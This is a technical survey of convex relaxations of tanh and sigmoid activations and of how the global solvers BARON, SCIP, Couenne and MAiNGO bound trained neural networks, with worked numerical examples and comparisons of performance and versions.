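The concave envelope's tangent point is $s \approx 0.458$, where the slope is 0.8162. The tangent line starts at $\tanh(-1) = -0.7616$ and reaches $-0.7616 + 0.8162 \approx 0.055$ at $x = 0$. The envelopes are therefore 0.25 apart at $x = 0$, where the true value of tanh is 0.

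The tangent point $t$ depends only on $u$, and $s$ depends only on $\ell$, so when the solver raises the lower end of an interval, it can keep $t$ and solve only for $s$.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos also prove that both envelopes have a continuous first derivative, although the second derivative jumps at the tangent point. The relaxation of a whole tanh network therefore has a continuous first derivative too. McCormick relaxations in general can have kinks, which rule out minimizing them with ordinary gradient-based methods.

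Because $\sigma(a) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \tanh(a/2)\big)$, the sigmoid's envelopes on $[\ell, u]$ are those of tanh on $[\ell/2, u/2]$, evaluated at $a/2$, halved and shifted up by one half. On $[-2, 4]$, for example, the tangent points are at about −1.54 and 0.92, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ lies between the envelope values 0.400 and 0.527.

### McCormick's rule through a layer

The envelopes bound one activation as a function of its own pre-activation. To bound a neuron as a function of the network's inputs, the solver must combine them with relaxations of the pre-activation. Suppose $q(x)$ has a convex relaxation $\breve q$ and a concave relaxation $\hat q$, and an outer function $\varphi$ has relaxations $\breve\varphi$ and $\hat\varphi$ on an interval that contains all values of $q$. Let $\xi_{\min}$ be a point where $\breve\varphi$ is smallest and $\xi_{\max}$ a point where $\hat\varphi$ is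 largest. McCormick's rule, in the form that Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, use, is

$$\breve\varphi\big(\operatorname{mid}(\breve q(x), \hat q(x), \xi_{\min})\big) \;\le\; \varphi(q(x)) \;\le\; \hat\varphi\big(\operatorname{mid}(\breve q(x), \hat q(x), \xi_{\max})\big),$$

where mid picks the middle one of three numbers. At a given $x$, the solver knows only that $q(x)$ lies between $\breve q(x)$ and $\hat q(x)$. The middle value is the point in that range where $\breve\varphi$ is smallest, or where $\hat\varphi$ is largest.

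The envelopes of tanh and sigmoid are increasing, so the lower bound always uses $\breve q$ and the upper bound always uses $\hat q$. For neuron $i$ of a layer whose inputs $z_j$ have relaxations $\breve z_j$ and $\hat z_j$, the rule becomes

$$\breve a_i = b_i + \sum_{w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}\breve z_j + \sum_{w_{ij}<0} w_{ij}\hat z_j, \qquad \breve z_i^{\,\text{new}} = \breve\varphi_i(\breve a_i),$$

and the upper relaxation follows by exchanging $\breve{\phantom z}$ and $\hat{\phantom z}$ throughout. The result is convex because an increasing convex function of a convex function is convex. The solver starts with the inputs, which are their own relaxations, and repeats the step for every layer. In parallel it computes the interval of each pre-activation, which it needs to construct the envelopes.

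The gap grows when a second neuron is added. Suppose $z = \tanh(x)$, with $x$ again between −1 and 2, is the input to $\tanh(-2z)$. At $x = 0$, the relaxation bounds $z$ between −0.199 and 0.055. The negative weight swaps these bounds, so the second pre-activation, $-2z$, lies between −0.109 and 0.398. Over the whole range of $x$, $-2z$ runs from −1.928 to 1.523, and the envelopes on that interval give a lower bound of −0.20 at −0.109 and an upper bound of 0.43 at 0.398. The true value is still 0, but the gap between the bounds has grown from 0.25 to 0.63.

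### Tanh from exponentials

A modeller whose solver lacks tanh, as BARON and SCIP did in 2018, has to choose an equivalent formula. Schweidtmann and Mitsos compare four common ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{e^x + e^{-x}}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{e^{2x}-1}{e^{2x}+1}, \qquad F_3 = 1 - \frac{2}{e^{2x}+1}, \qquad F_4 = \frac{1-e^{-2x}}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

All four formulas equal $\tanh x$ for every $x$, but their relaxations differ because McCormick's rules apply to the steps of each formula rather than to the function it computes. For $F_3$ on the interval from −1 to 2, the steps at $x = 0$ are as follows.

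| Expression | Range on the interval | Lower bound at 0 | True value at 0 | Upper bound at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{2x}$ | 0.135 to 54.598 | 1 | 1 | 18.290 |
| $v = e^{2x} + 1$ | 1.135 to 55.598 | 2 | 2 | 19.290 |
| $1/v$ | 0.018 to 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.5 | 0.867 |
| $1 - 2/v$ | −0.762 to 0.964 | −0.734 | 0 | 0.896 |

Most of the looseness comes from the first row. The exponential is convex, so its concave envelope is the chord from 0.135 to 54.598. One third of the way along, the chord is at 18.290, while the curve is at 1. The reciprocal $1/v$ is convex and decreasing, so its lower bound uses the largest possible $v$, which gives $1/19.290 = 0.052$. Its upper bound is the value at $v = 2$ of the chord between $1/1.135$ and $1/55.598$, which is 0.867. Multiplying by −2 swaps the two bounds. The final range is 1.63 wide, more than six times the width of the range from the envelopes.

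The other three formulas have a further weakness. Each contains $x$ in both the numerator and the denominator, and the rules treat the two as if they could vary independently. Wilhelm and colleagues call this the dependency problem. To see its effect, write the quotient as a product $pq$, with $p$ the numerator and $q$ the reciprocal of the denominator. If $p$ lies in $[\underline p, \overline p]$ and $q$ in $[\underline q, \overline q]$, McCormick's product rule bounds the product by

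$$\begin{aligned}
pq &\ge \max\big(\underline q\,p + \underline p\,q - \underline p\,\underline q,\;\; \overline q\,p + \overline p\,q - \overline p\,\overline q\big),\\
pq &\le \min\big(\underline q\,p + \overline p\,q - \overline p\,\underline q,\;\; \overline q\,p + \underline p\,q - \underline p\,\overline q\big),
\end{aligned}$$

and replaces $p$ and $q$ on the right by whichever of their own relaxations keeps the inequality valid. On the interval from −1 to 2 this gives:

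| Formula | Occurrences of $x$ | Range from interval arithmetic | Relaxation at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes of tanh | – | −0.76 to 0.96 | −0.20 to 0.05 |
| $F_3$ | 1 | −0.76 to 0.96 | −0.73 to 0.90 |
| $F_4$ | 2 | −6.27 to 0.96 | −4.66 to 0.73 |
| $F_1$ | 4 | −4.67 to 14.41 | −3.83 to 7.55 |
| $F_2$ | 2 | −0.76 to 47.21 | −0.73 to 15.95 |

The upper bound for $F_2$ is so high because the rule combines the large numerator at $x = 2$ with the small denominator at $x = -1$. $F_3$ contains $x$ only once, so interval arithmetic finds its exact range. Schweidtmann and Mitsos likewise found that $F_3$ was the tightest of the four on the interval from −1 to 1, but still considerably looser than the envelopes. The choice of form also greatly affects running time.

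The mirror image of $F_3$ is $2/(1+e^{-2x}) - 1$, the usual sigmoid formula after rescaling. On the interval from −1 to 2, its relaxation at $x = 0$ ranges from −0.66 to 0.73, which is slightly tighter than that of $F_3$. On the interval from −2 to 1, $F_3$ is tighter.

### Why some forms overflow

In standard double precision, $e^y$ overflows once $y$ passes about 710, so $e^{2x}$ overflows once $x$ passes about 355. Trained networks rarely have pre-activations that large, but a loose interval can reach this size after a single layer. On a pre-activation interval from −5 to 5, interval arithmetic gives $F_2$ an upper limit of about 22,000 instead of 1. If the next layer multiplies this by a weight of only 0.1, the solver must evaluate $e^{2x}$ at $x \approx 2{,}200$, and the computation fails. $F_4$ has the same problem for large negative inputs, and $F_1$ has it for both large positive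 and large negative inputs.

The crashes that Schweidtmann and Mitsos report largely fit this explanation. In reduced space, all four formulas ran on the test network with one hidden layer. On the compressor problem, whose networks have two hidden layers, $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_4$ overflowed and $F_3$ did not, and the same happened on the cumene plant problem. However, on every problem they tried in full space, including the one-layer network, MAiNGO overflowed with all four formulas and ran only with the envelopes. They blame the weak relaxations.

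A modeller who must use exponentials in full space can reduce the risk by declaring the bounds $-1 \le z \le 1$ for every tanh output, or $0 \le z \le 1$ for every sigmoid output. These bounds exclude no true solution and stop an overestimate in one layer from reaching the next.

### What the envelopes cost and gain

Envelopes take longer to compute than the rules for exponentials because their tangent points have to be found. Wilhelm and colleagues measured 0.90 microseconds for a sigmoid envelope and 0.22 for the relaxation of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. They then tested whether the tighter bounds make up for the extra time, using their solver EAGO, which works in reduced space like MAiNGO. They ran it on 100 networks with random weights, two to five inputs, and one to four hidden layers of two to five neurons each.

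With sigmoid activations, the envelopes reduced EAGO's average solution time from 4.16 to 1.09 seconds. BARON averaged 1.54 seconds and SCIP 6.37, both in versions from around 2021. These averages are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very slow runs. Because the networks are tiny and untrained, the results are better evidence for using envelopes than for ranking the solvers.

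In the same test, each solver wrongly declared four or five of the 100 sigmoid problems infeasible. The only constraints were bounds on the inputs, so every problem had a solution. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute such errors to rounding in the linear relaxations of badly scaled problems. In a verification query with $h \le 0$ as a constraint, a false report of infeasibility would look like a proof of the property.

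The paper's main theoretical addition concerns two newer activations, SiLU and GELU. SiLU is $x\,\sigma(x)$, and GELU is $x$ times the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both are convex in the middle and concave on either side, with inflection points at about ±2.40 for SiLU and ±1.41 for GELU. On an interval that contains both inflection points, the convex envelope consists of a line, a piece of the curve and another line, and the concave envelope is the chord. For SiLU networks, the envelopes cut the average time from 36.8 to 5.0 seconds. The paper also collects the envelopes of other activations, such as softplus and softsign.

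How fast a relaxation tightens as boxes shrink also matters. Near a smooth minimum inside the box, the margin exceeds $h^*$ by only roughly the square of the distance to the minimum. If the relaxation error shrinks only in proportion to a box's width, the solver must split the region around the minimum into many very small boxes before it can discard them. Wilhelm and colleagues tested several activations on a random network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. For most of them, the error shrank with the square of the width, which avoids much of this clustering.

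### The envelope of a whole neuron

A neuron with several inputs can be bounded more tightly than the best envelope of its activation allows, because that envelope treats the pre-activation as a single number in an interval and ignores which inputs produced it. For example, the neuron $\tanh(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1 has a pre-activation that ranges from −1 to 2, as before, and is zero along the line from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The activation envelopes give the same bounds, −0.199 and 0.055, at every point on this line. But $(0, 1)$ is a corner of the input box, and no average of other points in the box equals a corner, so both envelopes of the neuron over the box must take its exact value there, which is 0.

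Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, found a way to compute the exact envelopes of such a neuron over a box. They first remove inputs with zero weight, reverse the direction of inputs with negative weight, and rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. All weights are then positive, and the pre-activation runs from $b$ to $b + \sum_i w_i$. Let $\hat z$ be the tangent point of the activation's concave envelope on this interval, or the endpoint that replaces it. For a point $x$ other than the origin, let $x_i$ be its largest coordinate. The concave envelope of the neuron has three cases:

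1. If $w^\top x + b \ge \hat z$, it equals the neuron's value $\varphi(w^\top x + b)$.
2. If $w^\top x + b < \hat z$ but $w^\top x / x_i + b \ge \hat z$, it equals $\varphi(b) + \dfrac{\varphi(\hat z)-\varphi(b)}{\hat z - b}\, w^\top x$.
3. If $w^\top x / x_i + b < \hat z$, it equals $\varphi(b) + x_i\big(E_i(x_{-i}/x_i) - \varphi(b)\big)$.

Here $x_{-i}$ contains all coordinates except $x_i$, and $E_i$ is the concave envelope of the neuron with input $i$ fixed at 1. The first two cases give the same result as the activation envelope. In the third case, the ray from the origin through $x$ hits the face of the box where $x_i = 1$, and the formula interpolates linearly between the neuron's value at the origin and the value of $E_i$ at that point.

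The face has one fewer dimension than the box, so computing $E_i$ is a smaller problem of the same type, and the procedure repeats until it reaches one of the first two cases. For a neuron with $n$ inputs, evaluating the envelope at one point requires at most $n$ one-dimensional envelopes, each with its own tangent point. The convex envelope comes from the same procedure applied to $-\varphi(-z)$, which is also S-shaped.

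In the example, consider the point $(0.1, 0.8)$, where the pre-activation is again zero. The largest coordinate is $x_2 = 0.8$, and the ray meets the face $x_2 = 1$ at $x_1 = 0.125$. The pre-activation there is 0.25, below $\hat z = 0.458$, so the third case applies. On this face the neuron is $\tanh(2x_1)$, which is concave for $x_1 \ge 0$ and therefore its own concave envelope. The result is

$$-0.762 + 0.8\,\big(\tanh(0.25) + 0.762\big) \approx 0.044.$$

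The upper bound thus falls from 0.055 to 0.044 at this point and to 0 at the corner. On most of the line, from $x_1 \approx 0.16$ to 0.5, it does not change.

For convex activations, there is an explicit formula that uses only the neuron's values at corners of the box. Carrasco and Muñoz found no similarly simple formula for S-shaped activations, because corner values are not enough and the tangent point can change from one face to the next.

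### Does the tighter neuron envelope pay off?

*Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks* (Witte, Lüthje and colleagues, 2025) adds the neuron envelope to MAiNGO and tests it on tanh networks trained on the two-input test function that Schweidtmann and Mitsos used. With one hidden layer, the relaxation was clearly tighter near the corners of the box. With three hidden layers, the difference over the full box was below 1% and appeared only near the boundary. The pre-activation intervals of deeper layers are so wide that tanh is almost flat at both ends, and both relaxations become nearly constant. On smaller boxes, the difference was noticeable again.

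The neuron envelope had a modest effect on the search. For networks with six hidden layers of 20 neurons, it reduced iterations by 3.4% and computing time by 9.7%. With two hidden layers of 60 neurons, it was 34% faster, although the number of iterations hardly changed. In the first version of the paper, Witte and colleagues reported longer times for the neuron envelope at every network size and blamed the extra one-dimensional envelopes. The revised tests used a newer version of MAiNGO and a different computer, so the gain in time seems to depend on the implementation.

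Shrinking the interval of every intermediate expression had a much larger effect. MAiNGO can do this using the slopes of its relaxations, called subgradients. This reduced time and iterations by up to a factor of 100 for the deepest networks, and it favoured the ordinary activation envelope over the neuron envelope. The ordinary envelope treats the weighted sum and the activation as separate steps, so MAiNGO can shrink the pre-activation interval and build a tighter envelope on it. The neuron envelope treats both steps as one function, so there is no pre-activation interval to shrink, and the technique helps only in the next layer.

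With this tightening switched on, the activation envelope was faster on the test function. In a model of an energy storage plant with 18 small networks, the neuron envelope needed 7.2% more iterations and 9.1% more time. Witte and colleagues suggest feeding the tightened pre-activation interval into the neuron envelope.

### Bounds that need not be convex

*Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (Zha, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach that doesn't require the relaxation to be convex. It bounds a function from below and above by sums of one-variable functions, such as $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$. Each term may have several minima, but the solver can minimize the terms one at a time and add the results. The bounds can therefore follow rises and dips that a convex function cannot.

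Zha and colleagues' tests include a neural network, but it uses ReLU, so the tests provide no evidence about tanh or sigmoid. The network has two inputs and four hidden layers of 40 neurons. On the full input box, the error of the McCormick relaxation was more than twice that of the separable bounds. The McCormick relaxation took 37 microseconds, or 181 with subgradients, while the separable bounds took between 1,390 and 5,750 microseconds. These times are not directly comparable, because a McCormick evaluation gives bounds at one point, while the separable functions give bounds over the whole box. Zha and colleagues leave tests inside a branch-and-bound solver to future work.

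## What each solver does with the network

BARON, SCIP and Couenne split a tanh neuron into elementary operations, add a variable for each intermediate result and solve a linear program over all these variables. MAiNGO runs the network as code that computes bounds along with values, and its linear program has only the network's inputs as variables. Even if the user writes the network as one nested formula, the other three solvers split it and add the intermediate variables.

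The neuron $z = \tanh(a)$ with $a = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ from the previous section shows the steps. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so $a$ ranges from −1 to 2. Of the four solvers, only MAiNGO has a relaxation for tanh itself. For the others the model has to contain exponentials, for example in the form $F_3$:

$$z = 1 - \frac{2}{e^{2a}+1}.$$

### From a formula to linear inequalities

BARON, SCIP and Couenne handle this formula in roughly the same way. They introduce $w = e^{2a}$ and $r = 1/(w+1)$, which leaves the linear equation $z = 1 - 2r$ and two nonlinear equations, each with a function of one variable. Both functions are convex on their intervals, so any tangent is a lower bound and the chord between the endpoints is an upper bound. With tangents at $a = 0$ and $w = 1$, this gives

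$$\begin{aligned}
w &\ge 1 + 2a, & w &\le 0.135 + 18.154\,(a+1),\\
r &\ge 0.5 - 0.25\,(w-1), & r &\le 0.881 - 0.0158\,(w-0.135).
\end{aligned}$$

A linear program can contain these inequalities, though not the functions themselves.

The solver starts with a few tangents and adds more where the linear program exploits a gap. Suppose it returns $a = 0$, $w = 18.29$ and $r = 0.018$, which corresponds to $z = 0.964$. The true value of $1/(w+1)$ at $w = 18.29$ is 0.052, so the solver adds the tangent at that point,

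$$r \ge 0.052 - 0.0027\,(w - 18.29).$$

This cuts off the false solution and lowers the upper bound on $z$ at $a = 0$ from 0.964 to 0.896. More tangents cannot lower the bound further, because 0.896 is the bound from the curved relaxation of $F_3$, so any further reduction requires a smaller interval for $a$.

The solver can also work backwards through the equations to shrink intervals. In the earlier example, $z \le 0.5$ limited $a$ to about 0.549. Here the limit implies $r \ge 0.25$ and $w \le 3$, and since $x_2 \ge 0$, the weighted sum then gives $x_1 \le 0.775$. This procedure, called feasibility-based bound tightening, needs only interval arithmetic, so it is fast enough to run at every node of the search. The three solvers differ mainly in what else they do to shrink intervals, which variables they split, and how much of a formula they keep in one piece.

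### BARON

BARON adds an auxiliary variable for each intermediate result and relaxes products, quotients, powers, exponentials and logarithms with their known envelopes (Sahinidis, 2026, *BARON User Manual*). It then replaces the curved parts with linear inequalities, so it solves a linear program at each node of a purely continuous problem. By default, it uses four tangents for a convex function of one variable and up to four rounds of cutting planes per node. BARON also recognizes larger structures, such as quadratic and multilinear expressions, and has stronger relaxations for them. A network in the form $F_3$ contains no such structures because it consists of weighted sums, exponentials and reciprocals.

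BARON needs finite intervals for both the model's variables and the intermediate expressions. If the input box is bounded, the form $F_3$ provides them because its denominator never falls below 1, as long as the intervals stay small enough to avoid overflow.

Before branching, BARON simplifies the model and runs local searches from several starting points. Later it gets upper bounds from further local searches and from solutions of the relaxation that satisfy the original constraints. Finding a good upper bound $U$ early helps because several of BARON's methods for shrinking intervals depend on it.

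The manual calls these methods range reduction, and they give the solver the "reduce" in its name. Two of them propagate intervals, one through the linear constraints of the relaxation and the other through the nonlinear steps. Another uses the dual solution of the linear program. Suppose the program has the optimal value $L$, and a variable $v$ sits at its lower limit $\ell$ with reduced cost $\lambda > 0$, the rate at which the optimum rises when $v$ moves up. A solution better than $U$ must then satisfy

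$$v \le \ell + \frac{U-L}{\lambda}.$$

For example, with $L = -0.30$, $U = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, $v$ can exceed its lower limit by at most 0.7. This takes almost no extra computation because the linear program has already produced $\lambda$. BARON can also solve an auxiliary optimization problem for a single bound, or probe by testing part of a variable's range. Probing in particular can take a lot of computation, so BARON adjusts the amount automatically by default.

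If BARON can't discard a box, it chooses a variable and a branching point. Its default strategy adapts during the search, but the user can have it choose the variable with the largest violation or the longest interval instead. Splitting the example neuron's pre-activation at 0.5, the middle of its interval, reduces the gap between the bounds at $a = 0$ from 1.63 to 0.65. Splitting $x_1$ in the middle leaves $a$ between −1 and 1 in one half, where the gap is still 1.16. But splitting $x_1$ also narrows the intervals of the other neurons that depend on it, while splitting $a$ affects them only through bound tightening.

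Zhang and Sahinidis (2025), in *Solving continuous and discrete nonlinear programs with BARON*, describe the main additions to the solver over the past decade, including hybrid relaxations, linear and nonlinear presolve, better convexification and new heuristics. The Optimization Firm's *BARON Release Notes* (2026) list many improvements for integer, quadratic and bilinear problems between 2024 and 2026, but far fewer that would affect a network's chain of exponentials and reciprocals. More general work on scaling, bound tightening and branching could still help.

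The release notes also list errors that could cause a wrong verdict on a query. Before version 2026.5.28, BARON could in rare cases ignore variable bounds. A fix in July 2025 removed overflows that had caused false reports of infeasibility on badly scaled models. Another in December 2025 restricted a dual-based test during probing to linear programs that BARON classifies as numerically safe.

### Giving BARON the lines it lacks

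BARON does not accept a user's own function with its own relaxation, but it does accept extra constraints that serve only the relaxation. Sahinidis recommends them for redundant inequalities that strengthen the lower bound, since BARON leaves them out of feasibility tests and local searches. A modeller can use them to supply the straight parts of the tanh envelopes. For the example neuron, slightly rounded outwards, these are

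$$0.5816\,a - 0.200 \;\le\; z \;\le\; 0.8162\,a + 0.055.$$

At $a = 0$ the two lines bound $z$ between −0.200 and 0.055, while the exponentials bound it between −0.734 and 0.896. The lines remain valid when the interval shrinks, but BARON does not recompute them. After a split at $a = 0.5$, the exponentials give bounds of −0.35 and 0.30 on the left part, so the lines are still tighter. On the smaller interval from −0.25 to 0.5, the exponentials give −0.11 and 0.13, so the lower line no longer helps. The lines should therefore be most useful near the top of the search tree.

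The modeller must compute such lines from valid pre-activation intervals and round them outwards. Sahinidis warns that BARON does not check these declarations and may silently return a suboptimal solution if one excludes the true optimum.

### SCIP

SCIP stores every nonlinear constraint as an expression graph, in which each node is a variable, a constant or an operation on other nodes. Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues (2022), in *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8.0*, list the operations: sums, products, constant powers, exponentials, logarithms, an entropy function, sine, cosine and absolute value. The list contains neither tanh nor division, so SCIP represents $1/(e^{2a}+1)$ as a sum raised to the power −1. During presolving, SCIP merges identical subexpressions, so a neuron that appears several times in a nested formula becomes one node with at most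 one auxiliary variable.

In the simplest case, SCIP gives an auxiliary variable to every subexpression that is not already a variable. Its nonlinear handlers can reduce the number of auxiliary variables by recognizing a larger structure and relaxing it as a whole. One handler detects convex and concave expressions. It can relax $e^{2a}$ without a separate variable for $2a$, and $1/(w+1)$ without one for $w+1$, which leaves the two variables $w$ and $r$ from the example.

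Another handler covers quotients of the form

$$\frac{\alpha y_1 + \beta}{\gamma y_2 + \delta} + \epsilon.$$

With $w = e^{2a}$, $F_2$ becomes $(w-1)/(w+1)$, which fits this pattern with $y_1 = y_2 = w$. It equals $1 - 2/(w+1)$, so a relaxation of the whole quotient can be as tight as that of $F_3$. The previous section's poor bounds for $F_2$ came from relaxing the numerator and the denominator separately. The tanh formulas may therefore rank differently in different solvers.

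The rule for concave functions can help even more with a nested formula. A linear function that lies below a concave function at every corner of a box lies below it everywhere in the box, so SCIP fits the tightest such function from the corner values. The same rule, reversed, bounds a convex function from above. In the nested example, the exponential $e^{4x_1 + 2x_2 - 2}$ is convex in the two inputs. If SCIP keeps the weighted sum inside the exponential, the corners give an upper bound of 3.76 at $(0.5, 0)$, compared with 18.29 from the chord in $a$. The upper bound on the neuron then falls from 0.90 to 0.58 at that point, and at the corner $(0, 1)$ it falls to 0, the neuron's exact value. The lower bound of −0.73 does not change. A box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, and SCIP does not compute these bounds for functions of more than 14 variables, so an image classifier would not benefit.

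At each node, SCIP first tightens bounds by propagating intervals forwards and backwards through the expressions, then solves the linear programming relaxation. If the solution violates a nonlinear equation, SCIP looks for a cutting plane, a linear inequality that excludes the solution. It branches if it finds none, or if the violation is small compared with the gap between the function and its relaxation, because then a smaller interval helps more than another cut. Since version 3.0 in 2012, SCIP has also had optimization-based bound tightening, which minimizes and maximizes individual variables over the relaxation. Many of its special cutting planes target quadratic terms, so they don't apply to a network written with $F_3$.

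SCIP chooses a branching variable from those whose bounds were used in relaxations it could not tighten. If one of these is an auxiliary variable, SCIP considers the original variables in the expression it represents. In the full-space formulation, the exponentials depend on the pre-activations $a$ and the inputs appear only in linear equations, so the candidates are the pre-activations, unless presolving has substituted the weighted sums back into the exponentials. In a nested formula, every relaxation error traces back to the inputs, so the inputs are the candidates. SCIP ranks the candidates by the size of the violation and by how much the bound rose after earlier splits on the same variable. It then splits the chosen variable's interval at a point between the variable's value in the linear program's solution and the interval's midpoint.

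To find upper bounds, SCIP passes the original nonlinear problem, without auxiliary variables, to a local solver such as Ipopt. It also checks feasibility on the original constraints. Before version 8, SCIP replaced the model with a reformulated one, and a solution that satisfied the reformulated constraints within tolerance could violate the original ones by more than the tolerance. Bestuzheva and colleagues give this as the main reason for the redesign in version 8.

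The current SCIP release is 10.1.0, which Debian (2026) had packaged by 21 September 2026. According to the release notes, version 10.0.0 introduced an exact solving mode free of rounding error, but only for mixed-integer linear programs. This mode covers ReLU networks encoded with a large constant (big-M), but not sigmoid or tanh networks. The notes from 10.0.0 to 10.1.0 list no new tanh operation.

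A user can add one, however. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) describes a design that lets users write plugins, and version 10.1.0 includes an example nonlinear handler for a potential function from physics. A similar handler could recognize $1 - 2/(e^{2a}+1)$ and return tangents and chords of the tanh envelopes, recomputed for the current interval. This would remove SCIP's main disadvantage on these networks, but the user would have to do some programming in C and might introduce an error in the new relaxation.

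### Couenne

Couenne uses the same method as BARON, with fewer additions. It rewrites every constraint until each nonlinear equation has the form $w_k = \theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is a single operation, such as a product, quotient, power, exponential or logarithm, on original variables and earlier auxiliary variables (Belotti, Lee et al., 2008). Identical expressions share an auxiliary variable. The neuron in the form $F_3$ becomes an exponential, a reciprocal and some linear equations, which Couenne relaxes with the same kind of tangents and chords as in the example.

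Couenne builds on other COIN-OR programs. Cbc manages the search tree, Clp solves the linear programs and Ipopt searches for local minima. At each node, Couenne tightens intervals, solves the linear program, adds violated inequalities and decides whether to split the node.

The 2008 paper is mainly about bound tightening and branching. Couenne runs feasibility-based tightening routinely. It also has two methods that take more computation, which it uses mainly near the top of the tree, where a smaller interval benefits all later nodes. The first solves two linear programs per variable to find its smallest and largest possible values. The second, aggressive bound tightening, starts from a known local solution and tests a part of a variable's interval that excludes that solution. If interval propagation shows that this part contains no better solution, Couenne removes it.

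The test could start from a local minimum where a neuron has $a = -0.4$ and temporarily assume $a \ge 1$. This raises the lower limit of $z$ from −0.762 to 0.762, and Couenne propagates the new limit to the later layers and the margin. If the margin then has to exceed the best known value, Couenne shrinks the interval of $a$ to $[-1, 1]$. This works well only if the neuron strongly influences the output, because the intervals of the other neurons stay as wide as before.

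Couenne can split either an original or an auxiliary variable. Belotti, Lee and colleagues tested strong branching, which tries several splits and compares the resulting bounds, and reliability branching, which replaces these trials with estimates once a variable has enough history. They also considered violation transfer, which attributes the error of an auxiliary variable to the variables it depends on.

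Belotti still maintains Couenne, but it has developed far less than BARON and SCIP. Its releases are in the 0.5 series, and its method is essentially the one in the 2008 paper. It remains useful as an independent open-source check on small networks. For tanh it offers no advantage over SCIP, which has the same basic relaxation, more ways to keep expressions together and a documented interface for adding new ones.

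### MAiNGO

MAiNGO accepts the margin as a function written in code. The code only has to implement a factorable function, according to *McCormick-based Algorithm for mixed-integer Nonlinear Global Optimization* by Bongartz, Najman and colleagues. A loop over the layers of a network meets this condition. MAiNGO can run the same code with ordinary numbers to compute the margin's value, or with objects from the MC++ library to compute bounds on it.

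Each MC++ object holds an interval for the current box, the values of the convex and concave relaxations at one point, and a subgradient of each relaxation. A subgradient is the slope of a linear function that meets the relaxation at that point and stays below the convex relaxation or above the concave one. The library carries these values through every weighted sum and activation with McCormick's rule, and uses the chain rule to compute the subgradients. Schweidtmann and Mitsos added the tanh envelopes to the library, so a neuron can be written without exponentials.

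In the version they tested, MAiNGO evaluates the relaxations at the centre of the box. For the example neuron, the centre is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $a = 0.5$. The convex envelope there lies on its straight part and the concave envelope on the tanh curve, which gives

$$1.163\,x_1 + 0.582\,x_2 - 0.781 \;\le\; z \;\le\; 1.573\,x_1 + 0.786\,x_2 - 0.717.$$

There are no variables for $a$, $w$ or $r$. For a whole network, the result is a single linear function that lies below the margin, however many layers the network has.

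MAiNGO then minimizes this linear function over the box. With further constraints this requires a linear programming solver, but for a query with only an input box the solution has a closed form. If $\bar x$ is the centre, $s$ the subgradient and $[\ell_i, u_i]$ the interval of input $i$, the lower bound is

$$L = \breve h(\bar x) - \frac12 \sum_i |s_i|\,(u_i - \ell_i).$$

A single linear function can approximate the curved relaxation poorly. In the example, the lower linear function reaches −0.781 at the corner $(0,0)$, close to the true minimum of −0.762. The upper one reaches 1.64 at $(1,1)$, although the neuron never exceeds 0.964, a limit that interval arithmetic alone gives. Splitting the range of $x_1$ at its midpoint reduces 1.64 to 1.18. MAiNGO's small linear programs give weak bounds on large boxes, so it relies on processing many boxes quickly.

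Schweidtmann and Mitsos used two methods to shrink the input intervals. The first is the dual-based rule that BARON also uses. The second minimizes and maximizes one input at a time over the linearized problem, skipping bounds that an earlier linear program has shown to be nearly tight. For a network with 2 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the second method requires at most 4 linear programs. Applied to all 83 variables of the full-space formulation, it would require up to 166, each larger. MAiNGO can also use the subgradients to narrow the intervals of intermediate expressions, which greatly reduced running times on deep networks in tests by Witte and colleagues.

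Upper bounds come from a local search with the SLSQP algorithm. Evaluating the network at the centre of the box also gives a valid upper bound. When Schweidtmann and Mitsos did this instead on their cumene plant problem, they completed about 2.3 times as many iterations in the same time. Once a local search has found the minimum, repeating the search at every node wastes time. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (Georgiou, Jungen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern with Gaussian processes, another kind of learned model. When MAiNGO was stopped after 30 minutes, only the lower bound was still changing.

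MAiNGO next takes the box with the lowest bound and cuts it in half along its longest edge. This rule does not account for how strongly each input affects the margin. MAiNGO therefore splits an input with a weight near zero as often as an important one if their intervals are equally long, unless bound tightening shortens one of them. The rule takes little computation, and all boxes eventually shrink in every direction, which is necessary for the bounds to converge.

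Bongartz and colleagues caution that the relaxations do not account for rounding errors, so MAiNGO cannot fully guarantee its results.

### Supported functions, licences and versions in 2026

| | BARON | SCIP | Couenne | MAiNGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | No | Not built in | No relaxation of its own | Yes, with envelopes |
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User-defined relaxations | Only as extra constraints | Yes, through C plugins | Only by changing the source code | Yes, by extending MC++ |
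| Parallelism | Threads, mainly for subsolvers | Concurrent solving, or parallel tree search with UG | None | MPI, in builds from source |
| Licence | Commercial, with a small free version | Apache 2.0 | Eclipse Public License | Open source |
| Version | 2026.9.10 | 10.1.0 | 0.5 series | 0.8.1 in March 2025, beta |

BARON and SCIP still lack a built-in tanh. According to Schweidtmann and Mitsos, neither allowed user-defined functions or relaxations in 2018. SCIP now allows them through plugins, but BARON allows only the additional constraints. Modelling tools that accept a tanh layer for either solver must therefore translate it into exponentials.

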